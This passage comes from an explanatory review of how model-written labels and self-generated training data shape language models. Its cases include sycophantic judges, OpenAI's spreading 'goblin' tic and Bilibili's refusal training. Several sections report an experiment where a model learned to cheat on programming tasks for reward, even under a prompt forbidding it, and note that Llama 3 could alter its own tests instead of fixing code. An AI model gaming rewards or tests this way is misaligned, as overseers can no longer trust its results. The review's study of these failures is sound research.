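The averages in the Meta study also hide large differences between datasets. When a user made an invalid moral claim, people on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, the largest margin among the categories reported for that site. In Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries, raters favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues stress that the preference for agreement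 is often strongest where agreement is appropriate, which is true of only some of the data.

The SFT finding matters more in self-training, because a sycophantic model that writes the answers for its own SFT can pass on its sycophancy before any judge compares two answers. Correcting only the preference labels would come too late to prevent that.

### From a biased label to a biased model

An audit of labels cannot establish what a model will learn from them. For example, if the model flatters the user in every answer, the judge's bias toward flattery will not affect which answer it prefers. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine whether models trained with their five reward models acquire the same biases.

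Bhattacharjee and colleagues traced one bias, a preference for sycophantic answers, from judge to trained model. They searched thousands of values, such as supportiveness and empathy, for 20 that were likely to make a judge favour such answers. Claude Opus turned each value into instructions for a judge. These did not mention sycophancy, but those for social harmony told the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers also prepared instructions favouring the opposite of each value. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B with each judge's scores as the reward.

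After 1,000 steps, models whose judges emphasised the value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for models whose judges favoured its opposite. With a neutral judge, the rate was 37.9%. The difference between emphasising the value and favouring its opposite was 0.3 points after ten steps, 1.1 after 250, 1.7 after 500 and 2.95 at the end, so it was still growing when training stopped. The difference appeared for all 20 values. For 20 values picked at random, the effect went in both directions.

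The effect is modest, even though the researchers selected the instructions to produce it. But it does show that a bias in a judge's instructions can reach the trained model and build up there, at least in one small model.

An audit can also find no bias in a judge whose labels still produce a biased model. In the *Alignment Tampering* experiment of Hahm and colleagues, an audit that changed only the planted keyword would have found that GPT-4.1 did not favour it. Yet training on GPT-4.1's rankings made the model use the keyword more, because the keyword appeared in better answers. To catch this, an auditor would have to examine which features occur together in the training pairs, as well as how the judge reacts to each feature.

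### The case for machine labels

Model judges have to be compared with the human labels they replace, which are far from perfect. In a 2023 study of chat answers by Zheng and colleagues, cited by Yang, Hu and colleagues, two people agreed on the better answer 81% to 82% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with people 80% to 85% of the time. A judge that disagrees with a human rater on one pair in five may therefore be at least as reliable as a second human rater, although agreement rates do little to show which of them is right.

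*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, from Google, is the best-known comparison of training results. Human raters compared summaries from models trained with reinforcement learning, one on human labels and the other on a language model's labels. They preferred each model's summaries to those of an SFT baseline about 70% of the time, and liked the two models' summaries about equally in direct comparisons. A later version of the paper reported an improvement over the baseline even when the labels came from the same checkpoint that was then trained. This is close to having a model judge its own outputs, and it worked for a single stage of training on tasks where success was measured by human preference.

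Such a comparison cannot reveal a bias that people and models share. If both favor numbered lists, a model trained on either kind of label will write lists, and human raters will approve. Human labels do have many of the same faults as machine labels, such as the preference for structure and the votes for agreeable answers on Chatbot Arena. Human labels also vary with the people who give them, as the opposite results from Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment suggest.

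A practical advantage of machine labels is that developers can repair them. A developer who finds that a judge penalises hesitation, for example, can correct the judge and relabel the whole dataset cheaply. The rubric experiment offers limited support for this, because changing only the written instructions shifted the trained model's behaviour. But a judge's quirk can affect every pair in the dataset until a developer notices it.

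### Judging research proposals

Most of these audits rely on known answers or on flaws that a careful reader could find. Some of the judgements that developers would most like to delegate to models involve neither. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Baig and colleagues chose this task because automating such research would require models that can evaluate ideas as well as carry them out.

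The researchers who supplied the labels for *TASTE* discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. The final test kept only the 92 pairs on which they reported strong confidence. An experienced researcher would agree with these labels an estimated 77% of the time, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. A model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 out of 20 such tests, so the best model's result is barely distinguishable from luck. A reader of the paper's forum version doubted that either the models or the researchers had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

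Experts can also be wrong about which research will succeed, so a low score on this test shows disagreement with them, not necessarily bad judgement. Either way, a judge near chance is of little use for training. By the earlier formula for random errors, labels that are right 60% of the time require 25 times as many pairs as clean labels do to reach the same bound.

A model judge can also fail by approving nearly everything. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compared models' verdicts on whether research proposals were sound with those of experts who had read only the proposals. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B recognised every sound proposal but only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a harsher prompt, it recognised 55.6% of the unsound proposals but only 74.4% of the sound ones. If a developer kept every proposal approved under the standard prompt, the training data would include nearly all of the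 unsound ones.

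## Evidence from models released to the public

Most of the experiments so far used small models and changed one thing at a time. A commercial model goes through many stages of training, and its developer rarely explains a fault in public. In April 2026, OpenAI did explain a mostly harmless one, its GPT-5 models' habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures when nobody had asked about them.

### Goblins in the GPT-5 models

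OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for the check to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

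The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. Many were in responses to users who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality with instructions to be a playful mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The other third of the mentions came from responses without this personality, so its instructions could not be the whole cause.

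One reward used in reinforcement learning encouraged the Nerdy style. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the audited datasets, this reward scored the answers with those words higher. OpenAI did not publish the size of the difference. The comparison also does not show whether the reward favoured the words themselves or the playful writing around them. A preference for playful writing could have spread the words by itself, as a preference for helpful answers spread the keyword in *Alignment Tampering*.

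OpenAI applied the reward only to answers written under the Nerdy instructions, but as mentions rose in those answers, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the instructions. Ding's idea of a shared direction would predict this pattern. If training adds the same amount to a rare word's log-odds in every setting, the word's frequency rises by about the same factor in each, for instance from 1% to 2% of answers in one setting and from 0.01% to 0.02% in another.

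OpenAI then searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" turned out to be tics too, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI described a feedback loop in which a reward for playfulness makes creature words more common in the model's answers, developers reuse some of those answers for SFT, and the next round of training makes the model even more likely to use the words.

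### The fixes and GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the faulty reward and filtered out training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, OpenAI measured another increase in these mentions over GPT-5.4.

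OpenAI employees noticed GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning creatures as soon as they tested the model in Codex, so the company added an instruction to suppress it. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, forbids talk of creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. An instruction like this hides a habit without removing it from the model. OpenAI also published a command that lets users run Codex without the instruction.

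### What OpenAI measured and what it inferred

OpenAI measured the rise in creature words, their concentration under the Nerdy personality, and how much the reward signal raised the scores of answers containing them. It also found the words in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data. From this it inferred that reusing the model's answers had strengthened the habit, though it wrote only that later training can spread or reinforce a tic, "especially if those outputs are reused".

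The evidence from GPT-5.5 is inconclusive because the model may have received the faulty reward as well as the reused answers. To separate their effects, OpenAI would have to train two copies of a model without that reward and include the creature-word examples in only one copy's training data. Nobody has published such an experiment.

The account also omits absolute rates, so a rise of 175% could mean going from 4 to 11 answers in a thousand or from 4 to 11 in a million. The blogger andreeabogdanovici notes this omission in *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, and adds that the account doesn't show how much the reward, the SFT data and users who imitate the model each contributed to the effect.

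The first error in this case was in a reward, and OpenAI does not say whether a person, a program or a model produced the scores. The case is therefore good evidence that a badly chosen reward can strengthen a habit across several releases, but much weaker evidence about how much self-generated data contributed to the habit.

### Goblins in a controlled test

In an October 2026 experiment that addressed part of the question, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (*The Persona Hierarchy Model*) had a language model answer varied requests and always include the word "Goblin". They then used SFT to train two small models on such answers, with the same system prompt (standing instructions before the user's request) in every example. The table shows how often the trained models mentioned goblins under that prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", and on average under other prompts.

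| Training | Qwen3-4B: same prompt / other prompts | Llama 3.1 8B: same prompt / other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on goblin answers | 56.0% / 39.4% | 60.1% / 50.5% |
| The same, with a penalty for changing the model's behaviour under its default prompt | 61.0% / 4.5% | 64.0% / 6.1% |
| The same, mixed with the original model's own ordinary answers | 62.7% / 4.0% | 64.7% / 5.4% |

Fine-tuning on model-written text can therefore spread a verbal habit well beyond the setting in which the model learned it. However, the training prompt made a large difference. When it cast the model as a playful mentor, as Nerdy did, the rate under that prompt was 61.9 points higher than the average under the others. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to how close a prompt is to the model's default character. In their account, training under a plain prompt changes that default, which influences every answer,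 whereas training under an unusual prompt mostly changes a separate role.

If this explanation applies to GPT-5.5, the reused answers would have done the most harm if OpenAI had stored them without the Nerdy instructions that produced them. OpenAI has not said whether it kept the instructions with the answers.

Another of their experiments used reinforcement learning with a reward that a model could obtain by cheating on programming tasks. They trained the model under a single prompt and reused none of its answers for SFT. The cheating rate rose from 0% to 49.8% under that prompt and to between 41.8% and 54.7% under three others, one of which forbade cheating. A reward alone can therefore spread a behaviour from one setting to others, so goblins could have spread beyond Nerdy without reused answers.

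The last row of the table also shows self-generated data preventing a problem. Answers that the original model wrote before it learned the habit kept goblins out of nearly all other settings.

### Refusals in the model's own words

Developers at Bilibili, a Chinese video company, found that their model's own answers were better than human ones for training it to refuse dangerous requests. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe training a chat model with 1.9 billion parameters using DPO, with the model's ordinary reply as the rejected answer. For the chosen answer, they compared refusals written by people with answers the model wrote when instructed to refuse.

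Training on human-written refusals made the model refuse too often and forget earlier skills, while training on its own refusals taught it to turn down unsafe requests without these side effects. Li and colleagues' explanation is that the model was very unlikely to write the human refusals itself, so training had to force it towards unfamiliar text. They do not give refusal rates for either version, so the size of the effect is unknown.

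The developers' printed example suggests a second explanation. In the human-written refusal to a question about how to make a computer virus, the writer apologises, declines to answer "for now" and invites another question. That reply would fit any request, including a harmless one. The model's refusal describes the danger of viruses and explains how to protect a computer against them. Training on generic refusals could teach a model to refuse regardless of the subject, whoever wrote them. The developers would have needed equally specific refusals written by people to separate the effect of wording from that of authorship.

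The assumption behind these constructed labels is safer for refusals than for facts, because the developers already consider the request dangerous and can easily see whether the chosen answer declines it. The method gives no such assurance about knowledge. After DPO on all the preference data, which also covered writing and following instructions, the model's average score in Bilibili's own tests rose from 2.295 to 2.318 out of 3, but its knowledge score fell from 2.218 to 2.123.

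### Llama 3 and the need for a check

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports that its smaller models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, became much better at programming when they trained on data from a larger model. The largest, with 405 billion parameters, had no stronger model to learn from. In early experiments, training it on programming data it had generated did not help and could even make it worse. Meta published no figures for this comparison.

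To keep the model's errors out of its training data, Meta ran the code it generated. The model wrote programming problems, solutions and tests. Software checked each solution for syntax and style errors, and Meta ran the tests on it. When a check or test failed, the model received the error message and tried again. About 20% of solutions were wrong at first but passed after correction. Only dialogues that passed every check, about a million in all, entered the supervised fine-tuning data.

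This check is partly independent of the model, because a program either runs or does not. But the model wrote the tests, and after a failure it could change them instead of the solution. If it misinterpreted a problem, the same error could appear in both the solution and the tests. Meta acknowledged that the procedure only approximates correctness.

To reduce factual errors, Meta used passages from the pretraining data to check Llama 3's answers. Llama 3 wrote a question about a passage, answered it several times and judged the answers against the passage. If they were consistently informative but wrong, the model wrote a refusal, which became the training answer. A model that kept naming Sydney as Australia's capital would thus learn to decline the question, but would not learn that the capital is Canberra. Meta noted that pretraining data can be wrong, so it also added a limited set of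 labelled examples on sensitive topics where false statements are common.

Meta used earlier versions of Llama 3 to grade programming answers for correctness and style, without a reference to check them against, and kept only those with full marks. Benchmark results fell at first, mainly because the filter removed too many hard problems. Meta then revised answers to some of the hardest problems until they passed the model's grading.

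### Self-judged data in newer models

Chinese developers have since given the model a larger part in judging. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that judges its own answers during training on tasks that are hard to verify. DeepSeek supplied rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer) and trained the model to judge as well as to write, which required only a small, varied set of human annotations. When a rule or a test could determine whether an answer was right, DeepSeek used that instead.

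DeepSeek calls the resulting scores "highly robust", but its account of the judge includes no measurement of self-preference and no comparison with an independent judge. Even if a rubric awards a point for naming the correct capital, a model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is Australia's capital can still give that point to the answer "Sydney".

DeepSeek trained the final DeepSeek-V4 model on answers the model generated itself, with more than ten specialist models supplying the target probabilities for each next token. This lets a mathematics specialist correct the final model's mathematics. But DeepSeek also trained the specialists, presumably from the same pretrained model, so they could all share a misconception from pretraining.

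Other groups use more outside evidence. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several leading models scored each answer against a rubric, and the median score became the target for training a separate judge. Where a criterion had a checkable value, the judge also had to extract it correctly. Taking the median removes an error made by one model but not an error shared by most of them.

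The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) covers two models from 2025. The Chinese company Moonshot used explicit criteria both to produce data for Kimi K2 and to train the model on them. Baichuan M2, a medical model, answered a simulated patient over several turns, and a rubric generator supplied the criteria for scoring its answers. The survey considers this reward still grounded in human evidence, because medical records, real conversations and rubric standards determined what the evaluator learned to reward. That makes Baichuan M2 quite different from a model that relies only on its own memory, even though a machine assigned the scores in both cases.

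### Opinions carried by ordinary answers

A model's answers can pass on more than the facts they state. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used public-opinion questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They trained models on mixtures of the two groups' answers. When most of the examples gave one group's answers, the trained model usually favored those answers by an even larger margin. However, people had supplied those opinions, so this result does not isolate the effect of model-written data.

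Liu and colleagues took pairs of Llama 3.1 8B models with opposite leanings and had both answer the same 5,000 questions from a set of language puzzles, academic questions or school mathematics. They then trained smaller models on the answers. In every combination, a student leaned further towards its teacher's group than the opposing teacher's student did. The questions were identical, so the difference must have come from the teachers' answers.

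The students included Qwen and OLMo models, whereas earlier work on number sequences found little or no transfer between model families. Answers to varied questions probably carry more signs of a teacher's leaning than number sequences do. Because the students were different models from their teachers, this was distillation, and the comparison shows that a leaning can transfer but doesn't establish that it is amplified.

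A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture brought models back to neutral, however strong their original preference. DPO on a balanced mixture changed their preferences little. To neutralise a strong preference, DPO needed a clear majority of examples from the opposing side.

### Why false beliefs are harder to find

A program can count how often a model uses the word "goblin" without needing the right answer to any question. For Llama 3, Meta similarly identified overused phrases such as "I'm sorry" and reduced their share of the data. Other surface faults are just as visible. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that models trained directly on their own verification scores began to insert stray non-English text into stories. It also reports that an automatic measure of repetition rose from 11.51 to 13.58 under an existing rubric method and fell to 7.52 under the paper's own method.

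Language models' verbal habits are still much easier to find than to explain. The models are known for overusing words such as "delve" and "intricate". *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) reports that Juzek and Ward looked for the cause and found no evidence that the network's design, the way it picks words or the raw training data was responsible. Their results were consistent with training on human preferences contributing to the overuse, but did not establish that it does.

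A false belief is much harder to search for than an odd word like "goblin". It appears only when someone raises the subject, and a sentence that calls Sydney the capital of Australia looks like any other sentence about the country. Deleting every example that contains "Sydney" would remove mostly true statements, just as a ban on frogs would have removed legitimate mentions of them. An auditor has to think of checking each fact and needs a reliable answer to check it against. Users can report a goblin in a reply about tax, but those who share a misconception will not complain when the model repeats it.

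OpenAI could count the word, and users and staff had complained, yet the company retired Nerdy only about four months after its first count. It began training GPT-5.5 before it understood the cause. A factual error that nobody notices could plausibly pass through several more rounds of reuse.

Outsiders could judge that risk better if developers disclosed more about their data. The reports on Llama 3, Index and DeepSeek-V4 describe methods in some detail, but they do not give an error rate for the self-generated answers that passed filtering or track particular false beliefs from one version to the next. OpenAI has not published the share of GPT-5.5's SFT data that earlier models generated, or the share that contained creature words. Companies also choose which faults to disclose, and it is less embarrassing to admit that a model mentions goblins too often than to admit that training on its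 own outputs made a medical error more common.
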